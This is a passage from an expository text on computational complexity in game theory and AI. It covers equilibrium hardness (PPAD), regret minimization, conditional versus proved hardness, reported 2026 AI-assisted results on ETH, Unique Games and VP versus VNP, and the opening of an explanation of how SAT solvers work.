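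Rubinstein describes a game that makes two players look for a fixed point of a function f. Alice names a point a and Bob names a point b. Alice wants a to be as close as possible to b, and Bob wants b to be as close as possible to f(a). Suppose the points are numbers from 0 to 1 and f(x) = 1 − x/2. If both name 0.5, Bob would rather name 0.75. Alice would then want to switch to 0.75, and Bob to 0.625. They are both content only when a = b = f(a), which happens at 2/3.

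An ordinary game has a finite list of actions, so the proofs encode points in the probabilities with which players use their actions. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved PPAD-completeness for games with three or more players, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then proved it for two. The two-player proof relies on generalized circuits, which Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) study in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*. These are networks of gates whose variables take values from 0 to 1. A gate might require z to equal x + y, capped at 1. Outputs can feed back into earlier gates, so a program can't simply compute the values in order.

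### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. Penalty kicks in football are an example. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analyzed 1,417 of them in 2003 and found roughly these scoring rates, depending on whether the kick and the goalkeeper went to the kicker's stronger or weaker side:

| | Keeper goes to weaker side | Keeper goes to stronger side |
|---|---|---|
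| Kick to weaker side | 58% | 95% |
| Kick to stronger side | 93% | 70% |

The kicker can look for the probability p of aiming at the weaker side that guarantees the highest scoring rate v, whatever the keeper does:

58p + 93(1 − p) ≥ v
95p + 70(1 − p) ≥ v

These conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The best p is about 38%, which guarantees a scoring rate of almost 80% whatever the keeper does, so the kicker doesn't have to predict the keeper. A similar calculation shows that if the keeper goes to the weaker side about 42% of the time, the kicker can't do any better than this.

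The method works only for two players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and receives whatever makes the payoffs add up to zero. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as general two-player games.

### Correlated equilibria

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. A driver who goes alone gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and both lose 10 if both go. A traffic light shows green to one of them at random and red to the other. Neither gains by ignoring it, because a driver who sees red knows that the other sees green.

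Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a combination of strategies at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying (Fox 2024, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*).

A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium from the payoff table. For two players with 20 actions each, the unknowns are the probabilities of the 400 combinations of actions, and there are 760 conditions, one for each pairing of a recommended action with an alternative. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomize independently, so each of the 400 probabilities is a product of two unknowns, and the conditions are no longer linear.

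When players move several times, the payoff table becomes too large to write out. A player with 30 two-way decisions has more than a billion complete plans. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows that computing a normal-form correlated equilibrium in such games is in PPAD, and that it is PPAD-hard when the mediator may randomize over only a limited number of plans.

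The task gets easier if the mediator gives each recommendation only when the player needs it, an idea that Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced. Waiting can also lead to better outcomes. In Fox's example, a job applicant is hardworking or lazy with equal probability and can send one of two signals that take no effort, such as writing in blue or black ink. The employer gets 10 for hiring a hardworking applicant, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. A mediator picks a color at random and reveals it only to hardworking applicants. Lazy applicants guess right half the time, so an applicant with the right color is hardworking with probability 2/3. Hiring such an applicant is worth 6.67 on average, more than the 6 from hiring nobody. If the mediator had to announce complete plans in advance, lazy applicants would know the color too, and Fox shows that the employer would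 then never hire anyone.

### Choosing among equilibria

The crossing game without a traffic light has three Nash equilibria. Either driver can go while the other waits, or each can go with probability 1/11. A driver who knows all three still doesn't know whether to go, so the players may want to find the equilibrium that is best for both. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that finding the best equilibrium of a game is NP-hard, even with two players.

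Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a proof that is easy to illustrate with the three-guest dinner party. Each player names a decision ("Ann comes"), a guest, or one of the host's conditions, or passes.

- If both name decisions, each gets 2, or −1 if the decisions contradict each other.
- Naming a guest or a condition challenges the other player's decision. The challenger gets 0 if that decision is about the guest or meets the condition, and 3 otherwise. The other player gets −1.
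- If one player passes, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both pass, each gets a tiny amount.

Suppose both players pick at random among the three decisions of a suitable guest list, so each gets 2. A player who named a guest instead would get 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, and one who named a condition would get no more than that because at least one of the three decisions meets it, so neither switch would help. If the list broke a condition, a player who named that condition would get 3 every time. An equilibrium worth 2 to each player therefore exists exactly when a suitable guest list does, and otherwise the only equilibrium is for both to pass.

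Deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be harder when it must meet extra requirements. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) studies equilibria in which players use all their best responses. With three or more players, deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, even if the game is zero-sum.

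### Chess, forgetful players and causal games

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so a linear program could solve it in principle, but it would need a table with a row for every complete strategy. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. Since P and EXPTIME are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this generalized version of chess. Unlike the hardness of finding Nash equilibria, this result doesn't depend on any conjecture.

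Games can also be hard because players forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses a side before the whistle, forgets it and chooses again just before kicking. She can score only if the two choices match. This game has no Nash equilibrium. If her choices matched on the left more often than on the right, the keeper would always jump left, and she should then always choose right. The same holds with the sides reversed. If they matched equally often on each side, she would score at most a quarter of the time, but she could score at least half the time by always choosing the side that the keeper covers less.

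Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game with forgetful players has an equilibrium, even an approximate one, is complete for the class one level above NP. They point out that designers sometimes make AI agents forget on purpose, for privacy or to simplify a large game. A team whose members can't communicate behaves like one forgetful player.

A multi-agent influence diagram is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for the agents' decisions and payoffs. Fox proved that checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium in such a diagram is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as confirming that a 3-SAT instance has no solution. This holds even when the graph has low treewidth, which makes computing probabilities easy.

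The effect of an intervention can also depend on whether the other agents know about it. Suppose the city orders the parking company to check 30% of the time. If drivers know this, they will always buy tickets, because going without one now costs $6 on average. If they don't know, they will still go without one 15% of the time. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced causal games to answer questions about such interventions. The answer can differ from one equilibrium to another, so a program may have to consider all of them.

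### How close to an equilibrium can a fast algorithm get?

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, describe an easy method that guarantees ε = 1/2. In the parking game, it works as follows:

1. Pick any action for the driver, such as buying a ticket.
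2. Find the company's best response, which is not to check.
3. Find the driver's best response to that, which is not to buy a ticket.
4. Let the driver mix the two actions equally, while the company never checks.

The driver now loses $2 on average and could avoid that loss by never buying a ticket, a gain of 10% of the range of the driver's payoffs. The company could earn $9 instead of $2 by checking, a gain of 41% of its range. When strategies are chosen this way, neither gain can exceed half the player's range in any game, because the driver plays a best response to the company's action half the time, and the company's action is a best response to what the driver plays the other half.

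The best guaranteed error bound for two players was 0.3393 for fifteen years, and then 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li lowered it to about 0.30954 with an algorithm and proof that OpenAI's Codex developed. This error is still large, since a player might gain almost a third of the payoff range.

A slower method can find an approximate equilibrium with an error ε as small as desired. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that each player's equilibrium strategy can be replaced with a random sample of its actions. If each player has N actions, a sample of the order of log N / ε² is enough to estimate the payoffs of all the other player's actions at once. There is therefore an approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses with equal probability among the sampled actions, and a program can find it by trying every possible sample. For a fixed ε, this takes time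 N raised to a power of the order of log N. With a thousand actions and base-2 logarithms, N^log N is about 10³⁰, while N³ is 10⁹ and 2ᴺ has 302 digits.

Rubinstein showed that, for some small fixed ε, no algorithm is much faster than this if PPAD-ETH is true. PPAD-ETH is the conjecture that solving End of a Line takes at least 2^(n / (log n)ᶜ) time, where n is the length of the two circuits and c is some constant.

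The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 don't contradict PPAD-ETH. End of a Line can be translated into 3-SAT with a number of variables proportional to n, so these algorithms solve End of a Line faster too. But they reduce the exponent only by a factor of roughly √(log n) / log log n, and PPAD-ETH already allows for such factors, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

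In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) used GPT-5.6 to show that the sampling method is also close to the best possible when ε shrinks as the game grows. Halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent in its running time, and no other method can avoid most of this increase. The proof assumes PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had proposed. OpenAI proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in 2026, in the original form that *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes, so PPAD-ETH is the only assumption left.

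The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is about generalized circuits with errors. If every gate may be off by ε, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that finding a solution is PPAD-complete for every fixed ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time from 1/6 upwards. The conjecture says that the problem is still PPAD-hard, for some small ε, if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail completely. (This fraction can't be more than a fifth, unless every problem in PPAD is tractable.)

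Suppose each player in a large group has two actions and interacts with only three others. The proof implies that it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that leave nearly all players with almost nothing to gain by switching, even if a small fraction of them could gain a lot. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) had used the conjecture to show that some correlated equilibria are hard to approximate in games with continuous strategies, and that result no longer depends on an unproved conjecture either.

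Deng and colleagues showed that, assuming PPAD-ETH, allowing large errors doesn't make the problem easy once there are enough players. For every fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time for some number of players. Known fast algorithms for k players guarantee an error of about 1 − 1/k or somewhat less, which also approaches 1 as k grows.

The proof turns a hard game into a contest with more players. Each player submits a list of joint moves for the original game, and in every round a filter reduces the weight of lists whose moves score badly. A player gets 1 if its list keeps its full weight to the end, and 0 otherwise. After many rounds, the average payoff has to be close to 0. But if the lists don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, each player could have gained almost 1 by submitting a list that would almost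 certainly have kept its full weight, so the players were not at an approximate equilibrium of the contest.

### Regret matching

Players can also try to improve their strategies by playing repeatedly. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, keeps a running total for each action a of how much more the player would have earned by using it in every round so far:

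R(a) = Σ [ payoff of a in round t − payoff received in round t ]

In the next round, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. Suppose a player starts a game of rock-paper-scissors with rock and loses to paper, for a payoff of −1. Paper would have drawn, for a payoff of 0, and scissors would have won, for a payoff of 1, so the totals are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

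Counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, minimizes regret separately at every decision point of a game with several moves. It weights each payoff by the probability that chance and the other players' choices lead to that point. For example, in a small poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, two players each put $1 in the pot, get one card and may bet another $1. One player holds the queen and faces a bet from an opponent who always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack.

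1. The opponent has the king and bets with probability 1/6, and has the jack and bets with probability 1/12.
2. Calling loses $2 to the king and wins $2 from the jack, which is worth −2/6 + 2/12 dollars, or −16.7 cents.
3. Folding loses $1 either way, which is worth −25 cents.
4. The player has been calling half the time, which is worth −20.8 cents. The regret is therefore +4.2 cents for calling and −4.2 cents for folding.
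5. If both totals were 12.5 cents before, they are now 16.7 and 8.3 cents. The player will call two thirds of the time in the next round.

A program needs to store only a few numbers for each decision point, rather than one for every complete plan. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that small regrets at all the decision points add up to a small regret for the whole game, provided the players don't forget anything.

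Whatever the opponents do, the average regret per round falls at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound to a tenth. When both players use the method in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. If neither player could have earned more than ε extra per round by always using one action, those strategies form a 2ε-approximate equilibrium. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant of the method to compute a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand against this strategy, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

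The guarantee doesn't extend to other games. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing take turns, so that each goes half the time. Neither has any regret, since always going would have caused crashes and always waiting would have earned nothing. Yet their average strategies are to go with probability 1/2, and two drivers who did this independently would crash a quarter of the time. Low regret does guarantee that the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker version of correlated equilibrium in which players must decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear its recommendation. Programs may still play well without the stronger guarantee. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Pluribus, which learned with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

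### Learning that never settles

Even in zero-sum games, only the players' average strategies are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and their current strategies may keep cycling. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that multiplicative weights, a popular learning rule, moves players away from a mixed equilibrium and towards strategies that use some actions almost all the time.

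In other games, the averages may not settle either. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964, which we can describe as two shops choosing a red, green or blue window display each week. The first shop wants to match the second. The second wants to be one step ahead in the order red, green, blue, then red again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities. Now suppose each shop chooses the color that would have done best against the other's past choices. The first shop switches to green to match the second, the second moves on to blue, and eventually the first follows. Before each switch, the other shop's recent choices have to outweigh a longer history, so the runs of one color get ever longer and the averages never settle. The shops do better this way than in equilibrium, because one of them gets what it wants in nearly every week rather than in two thirds of them.

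Other learning rules have similar problems. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that when players adjust continuously without knowing each other's payoffs, no rule in a broad class leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. In 2023, Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that in some games no continuous rule can reach an equilibrium from every starting point, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. The complexity results also limit how quickly learning rules can work. If some simple rule always led to an equilibrium within polynomially many rounds, a program could simulate it and solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

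### Is an equilibrium a good prediction?

Economists often predict that people or firms will end up in a Nash equilibrium. The computer scientist Kamal Jain objected that "if your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." A computer could simulate a market, so if computers can't reliably find equilibria quickly, markets can't either. This limit applies even though nobody in the market is trying to compute an equilibrium.

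One reply is that the hard games are artificial, and that many real games are small or have helpful structure. In penalty kicks, for example, kickers should aim at their weaker side about 38% of the time, and Palacios-Huerta found that they did so 40% of the time. Keepers should go to that side 42% of the time, and they did. This reply works for such games, but it means that Nash's theorem alone doesn't justify the prediction. An economist also needs some reason to think that the players can find the equilibrium.

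Players might also stop at an approximate equilibrium because they don't notice small gains. Rubinstein's result makes this doubtful for very small errors, and Deng and colleagues' result makes it doubtful even for large errors when there are many players. For two players, nobody knows whether fast algorithms can reduce the error from 0.31 to a level that people would plausibly overlook.

Another reply is that an equilibrium describes stable behavior, not how people reach it. If people have kept the same strategies for a long time and have tried the alternatives, their strategies are probably close to an equilibrium. Hardness results don't affect this argument, but it gives no reason to expect that behavior will settle or, at the crossing, to expect any one of the three equilibria over the others.

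One could instead predict only that players will have low regret, which simple learning rules achieve quickly. But this rules out very little. At the crossing, the same driver could go every time, the two could take turns, or both could wait most of the time.

An equilibrium that is easy to compute can still be a bad prediction of what people will do. In 1995, Rosemarie Nagel asked groups of people to choose numbers from 0 to 100, with a prize for the number closest to two thirds of the average. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody should choose a higher number. If everyone sees this, nobody should go above 44, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. The first-round choices averaged about 37, so choosing 25 would have come much closer to the target than choosing 0.

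## Which of these hardness results are proved, and which rest on conjectures?

Some of the hardness results for the four tasks are proved unconditionally. Others hold only if certain complexity classes differ, which most theorists expect but nobody has proved.

| Status | Examples | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proved: no algorithm exists | planning with unbounded quantities; HTN planning in general; POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps | none |
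| Proved: no polynomial-time algorithm exists | planning from PDDL files; policies for compactly described MDPs; chess on an n × n board; teams that can't communicate; consistency of counterfactual claims | none |
| Conditional | STRIPS planning; POMDPs over a limited number of steps | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Conditional | exact inference in Bayesian networks | #P has no fast algorithms |
| Conditional | shortest plans in Blocksworld; best-scoring Bayesian networks; best Nash equilibria | P ≠ NP |
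| Conditional | finding any Nash equilibrium | P ≠ PPAD |

Each of the four assumptions implies those above it, so they get stronger from top to bottom. A proof that P and NP differ would therefore make every result in the table unconditional except the last, because finding a Nash equilibrium could still turn out to be easy.

Whether a task's hardness is proved or rests on a conjecture can depend on the form of the input. The hardness of planning rests on a conjecture if the input lists every action, but planning is provably intractable if the input is the much shorter PDDL text, because EXPSPACE contains EXPTIME.

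### The time hierarchy theorem

The undecidability results go back to Turing's argument about the halting problem. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a similar argument in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems in EXPTIME are not in P.

Consider a program D whose input is the text of another program. If the text has n characters, D does the following:

1. It runs the other program on that program's own text for up to 2ⁿ steps.
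2. It answers "no" if the other program has answered "yes" by then, and "yes" otherwise.

D needs exponential time. Suppose some program Q always gave the same answers as D but never took more than n¹⁰ steps. We can add blank lines to Q until its text has at least 59 characters, because from that length on n¹⁰ is smaller than 2ⁿ. If we give D this text, D has time to run Q to the end and then gives the opposite answer, so Q doesn't always give the same answers as D. The same argument works for any other polynomial, with enough blank lines.

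D's problem is in EXPTIME, so it reduces to generalized chess. A polynomial-time algorithm for generalized chess would therefore solve D's problem in polynomial time, which is impossible. The same argument rules out polynomial-time algorithms for every other EXPTIME-complete problem, and for NEXP-complete problems, because NEXP contains EXPTIME.

This argument doesn't separate P from NP. It needs D to run longer than every polynomial-time program, but a program that checks solutions to a problem in NP must run within one fixed polynomial time bound. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no argument that only runs other programs and reverses their answers can settle whether P equals NP. Such an argument would still work if every program could use the same outside source of answers, but they constructed one source with which P equals NP and another with which P and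 NP differ.

Since P differs from EXPTIME, at least one class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME must be strictly larger than the class before it, but nobody has proved which.

### P versus NP at the end of 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled many neighboring questions. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier posts on the same blog, describes the largest release, on October 6, of results from an internal OpenAI model that solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematics problems it tried. The results did not include a proof that P differs from NP, "surely not for lack of trying."

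In late November, after a further series of proofs, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Such a proof would confirm what most theorists already believe. None of the new results is evidence that P equals NP.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

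P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT. It would allow an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. Researchers have lowered the running time from 2ⁿ to about 1.307ⁿ, but ETH implies that the base cannot fall below some constant greater than 1.

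OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026. Their algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT instance in 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps. For long enough inputs, this is fewer than 1.01ⁿ steps, or cⁿ steps for any other fixed c above 1. OpenAI also had its proof checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the bound in the Lean version is slightly weaker but still refutes ETH.

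*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one of OpenAI's methods with a small example, restated here as a dinner party. Ann or Ben must come, and Ben or Cleo must come. Five of the eight possible guest lists work, but we can't get that number by counting the solutions of each condition separately and multiplying, because Ben appears in both conditions.

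The method adds a parameter T. In the second condition only, it replaces Ben with a weighted mix of Ben and Cleo, with weights 1 − T and T. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition involves only Cleo, so the two conditions have no guest in common. There are three ways to meet the first and one way to meet the second, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The program also computes the slope of the line, −2, and uses it to calculate the true count at T = 0, which is 5.

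For a large instance, the line becomes a curve, and the program has to evaluate it at several dial settings that split the guests into small groups. As the number of guests grows, each group makes up a smaller share of the total, so the program never has to try all combinations of any fixed fraction of the guests. OpenAI proved its best bound with a different method, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

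### How large is the saving?

The O in the exponent hides a constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms have base 2, the exponent is smaller than n when log log n is smaller than √(log n). At n = 65,536, log n is 16, so both sides are 4. Only past this point does the exponent stay below n for good, and then it falls behind very slowly:

| Variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 100% |
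| 2²⁰, about a million | 97% |
| 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion | 75% |
| 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷ | 50% |

The running time is still far above any polynomial. With 2⁶⁴ variables, an n³ algorithm would take 2¹⁹² steps, while the formula gives 2 to the power of about 14 quintillion.

The real constants are much larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculated, using natural logarithms, that a constant of 3 would already delay any gain over trying every guest list until there are about 10¹²⁶ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. They then traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and found that, for instances with at most a few conditions per variable, it does not guarantee any gain over trying everything until the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

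The crossover point, where a new algorithm starts to beat the best older one, is just as remote for Anthropic's algorithm. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated it from the main term of the proved bound. For instances with as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin's improvements lowered it from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to 2⁴²⁰, or about 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, they lowered the estimate from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion).

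Refining the algorithm can't close this gap, because Majdoddin proved that no algorithm with the same basic design can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A usable algorithm would need a new idea, and ETH no longer gives a reason to think none exists. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, thinks the result opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing.

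### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show how slow algorithms for other problems must be. Brunner and colleagues propose basing these bounds instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), an older conjecture that Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm can solve satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. An algorithm with an exponent of L^0.99 would refute SH, but one with an exponent of L / log L would not. The new algorithms don't contradict SH because they divide the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of L.

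The traveling salesman problem for points on a flat map shows how a bound carries over. A 3-SAT instance with s variables and conditions in total can be translated into a map with about s² points. An algorithm that solved the problem for L points in 2^(L^0.49) steps would therefore solve the 3-SAT instance in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which contradicts SH. So under SH the exponent can't be any power of L below √L. Under ETH it couldn't even be √L / log L. Brunner and colleagues proved that replacing ETH with SH causes the same small loss for every reduction that lengthens the input by at most a fixed power. They also give a version for randomized algorithms. The exponential bound for reinforcement learning that fell with ETH relied on an assumption of this kind.

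SH can't replace ETH for finer distinctions between running times. Known methods for coloring a graph of treewidth k with as few colors as possible take time that grows roughly like kᵏ. ETH implies that nothing much better is possible, but SH doesn't rule out 2ᵏ. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, shows that another standard conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], still rules out a substantial improvement of this kind, provided one can compute how large k must be before the improvement takes effect. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can find k people who are all friends with each other among n people in time that is a computable function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n, such as 2ᵏn³.

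Refuting ETH would therefore change estimates of how hard many problems are, but it would not move any of them into P. The results in the table do not depend on ETH.

### Unique Games and approximation

The October release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where the variables are like clocks with p hours and each equation fixes how far one clock is ahead of another. If all the equations are consistent, we can set one clock and work out the others from it. But if we know only that some setting satisfies 99% of the equations, then for large enough p it is NP-hard to find a setting that satisfies even 1% of them. OpenAI's proof comes with a Lean version.

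The result determines how good a guaranteed approximation can be for many optimization problems. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible sit apart. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half the pairs on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a better method in 1995. It places the guests on a high-dimensional sphere, with quarrelling pairs far apart, and cuts the sphere in half at random. This separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best seating plan.

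Researchers later showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. The same holds for a large family of problems in which an agent tries to satisfy as many constraints as possible and each constraint involves only a few variables. Methods like Goemans and Williamson's give the best guarantee for all of these problems, unless P equals NP. In messages that Aaronson quotes, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz points out that OpenAI also proved these limits for the main applications without relying on the conjecture.

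Before October, these limits depended on both the Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP. Now that the conjecture has been proved, they depend only on P ≠ NP. The approximation limits for POMDPs and Bayesian networks described earlier never depended on the conjecture, so its proof doesn't change them.

### VP, VNP and exact counting

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs, both with Lean versions, that the algebraic classes VP and VNP differ. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the result by comparing two formulas. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 13 rows, both have more than six billion terms. Gaussian elimination still computes the determinant quickly, but the new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the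 permanent in polynomially many steps.

This has a direct consequence for exact inference. Suppose each of n applicants picks one of n vacancies at random, and applicant i has probability aᵢⱼ of being suitable for vacancy j. The probability that all the applicants pick different vacancies and are all suitable is PERM(A) / nⁿ. For two applicants with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.8), it is (0.72 + 0.20) / 4 = 23%. A Bayesian network can describe this situation using small tables. Variable elimination only adds and multiplies table entries, so we can prove, without relying on any conjecture, that it takes more than polynomial time on these networks whatever order it uses.

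Besides adding and multiplying, an ordinary program can compare numbers, inspect their digits and treat zeros differently. VP ≠ VNP doesn't rule out a fast exact method that does these things, so the general hardness of exact inference remains conditional. VP ≠ VNP doesn't rule out good estimates either. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a fast randomized method that approximates the permanent to within any chosen percentage if no entry is negative.

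### What would change if P equaled NP?

A proof that P equals NP might change nothing in practice. In 1973 Levin described a method that runs all programs side by side, gives longer programs a smaller share of the time, and checks their outputs. If P equals NP, this method already finds solutions to 3-SAT in polynomial time whenever they exist. But a program 1,000 bits long gets only about one step in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the method is too slow to be useful.

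A practical fast algorithm for 3-SAT would break most encryption, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) points out. The post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while encryption remains secure. Such an algorithm would affect some of the four tasks more than others.

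If P equaled NP, a planning agent could quickly find the shortest plan of manageable length by solving the formula for each plan length in turn. Optimal delivery rounds and shortest Blocksworld plans would become easy to find. Planning with no limit on length might stay hard, because P could equal NP and still differ from PSPACE. P = NP also wouldn't shorten any plan, so the one that turns on fifty lights would still take a quadrillion steps.

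The algorithm would help less with decisions under uncertainty. It could find the best policy for an agent without memory if the input lists every state, because such a policy is short and easy to check. A policy that depends on the whole history is usually too long to write down, so POMDPs might remain intractable even over a limited number of steps. Compactly described MDPs would certainly remain intractable.

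A fast algorithm for NP would help causal reasoning a great deal. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 how to use one to estimate the number of solutions to within any chosen percentage. An agent could therefore estimate any probability in a Bayesian network to within 1% of its true value, even after making observations. It could also find the best-scoring graph for its data and check whether an event was an actual cause. But the hospital still couldn't tell whether the drug would have helped its patient, because both models fit all its data equally well.

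An agent facing other agents could find a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game from its payoff table, and could also find the best one. Chess on an n × n board would remain intractable. The drivers at the crossing would gain nothing, since they can already find all three equilibria of their game.

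## Why can computers solve many instances of problems that are hard in general?

Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, yet when checking computer chips and software, programs routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. The hardness results concern the worst instances of each size, so they are consistent with this success. The instances people meet in practice may have a structure that a program can exploit, or hard instances may be rare among them. Sometimes a good answer is enough, even if nobody can prove that it is the best.

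### When the difficulty depends on one number

Suppose a host has invited 1,000 people, and 5,000 pairs of them don't get along. The host wants to withdraw at most ten invitations so that no such pair is left. This problem is called Vertex Cover, and it is NP-complete. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten people, but the host can do much better:

1. Pick any pair that doesn't get along. At least one of the two has to go, so consider both options.
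2. For each option, pick another remaining pair and again consider both options.
3. End a branch when no pairs are left or ten people have gone.

The search has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches and takes about ten million steps. If the host may withdraw up to k invitations, the time is roughly 2ᵏ times the length of the list of pairs.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps. Here n is the input length, k is some other number that describes the instance, f is any computable function, and the power c doesn't depend on k. The time may grow extremely fast with k. With k = 60, for example, the host's method could need more than 10¹⁸ branches. But when k is small, even very long inputs are manageable.

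Not every parameter helps in this way. If the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] from the previous section is true, no such algorithm exists for finding k people who all get along, even though the task looks similar.

Treewidth, which limits the computation needed for inference in Bayesian networks, also works as a parameter for SAT. Dias and Lima explain the idea with an extreme case in which 100 guests fall into two groups of 50 and no condition involves both groups. A program can then handle each group separately, so it has to try 2 × 2⁵⁰ lists instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

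### How SAT solvers learn from contradictions

Most modern SAT solvers use clause learning, where "clause" is the technical term for a condition. Suppose the conditions for a large dinner include these three:

- If Ann and Cleo come, Dan comes.
- If Ann and Dan come, Eve comes.
- Cleo and Eve don't both come.

A solver might proceed as follows.

1. It guesses that Ann comes, and then makes guesses about 20 other guests whom these conditions don't mention.
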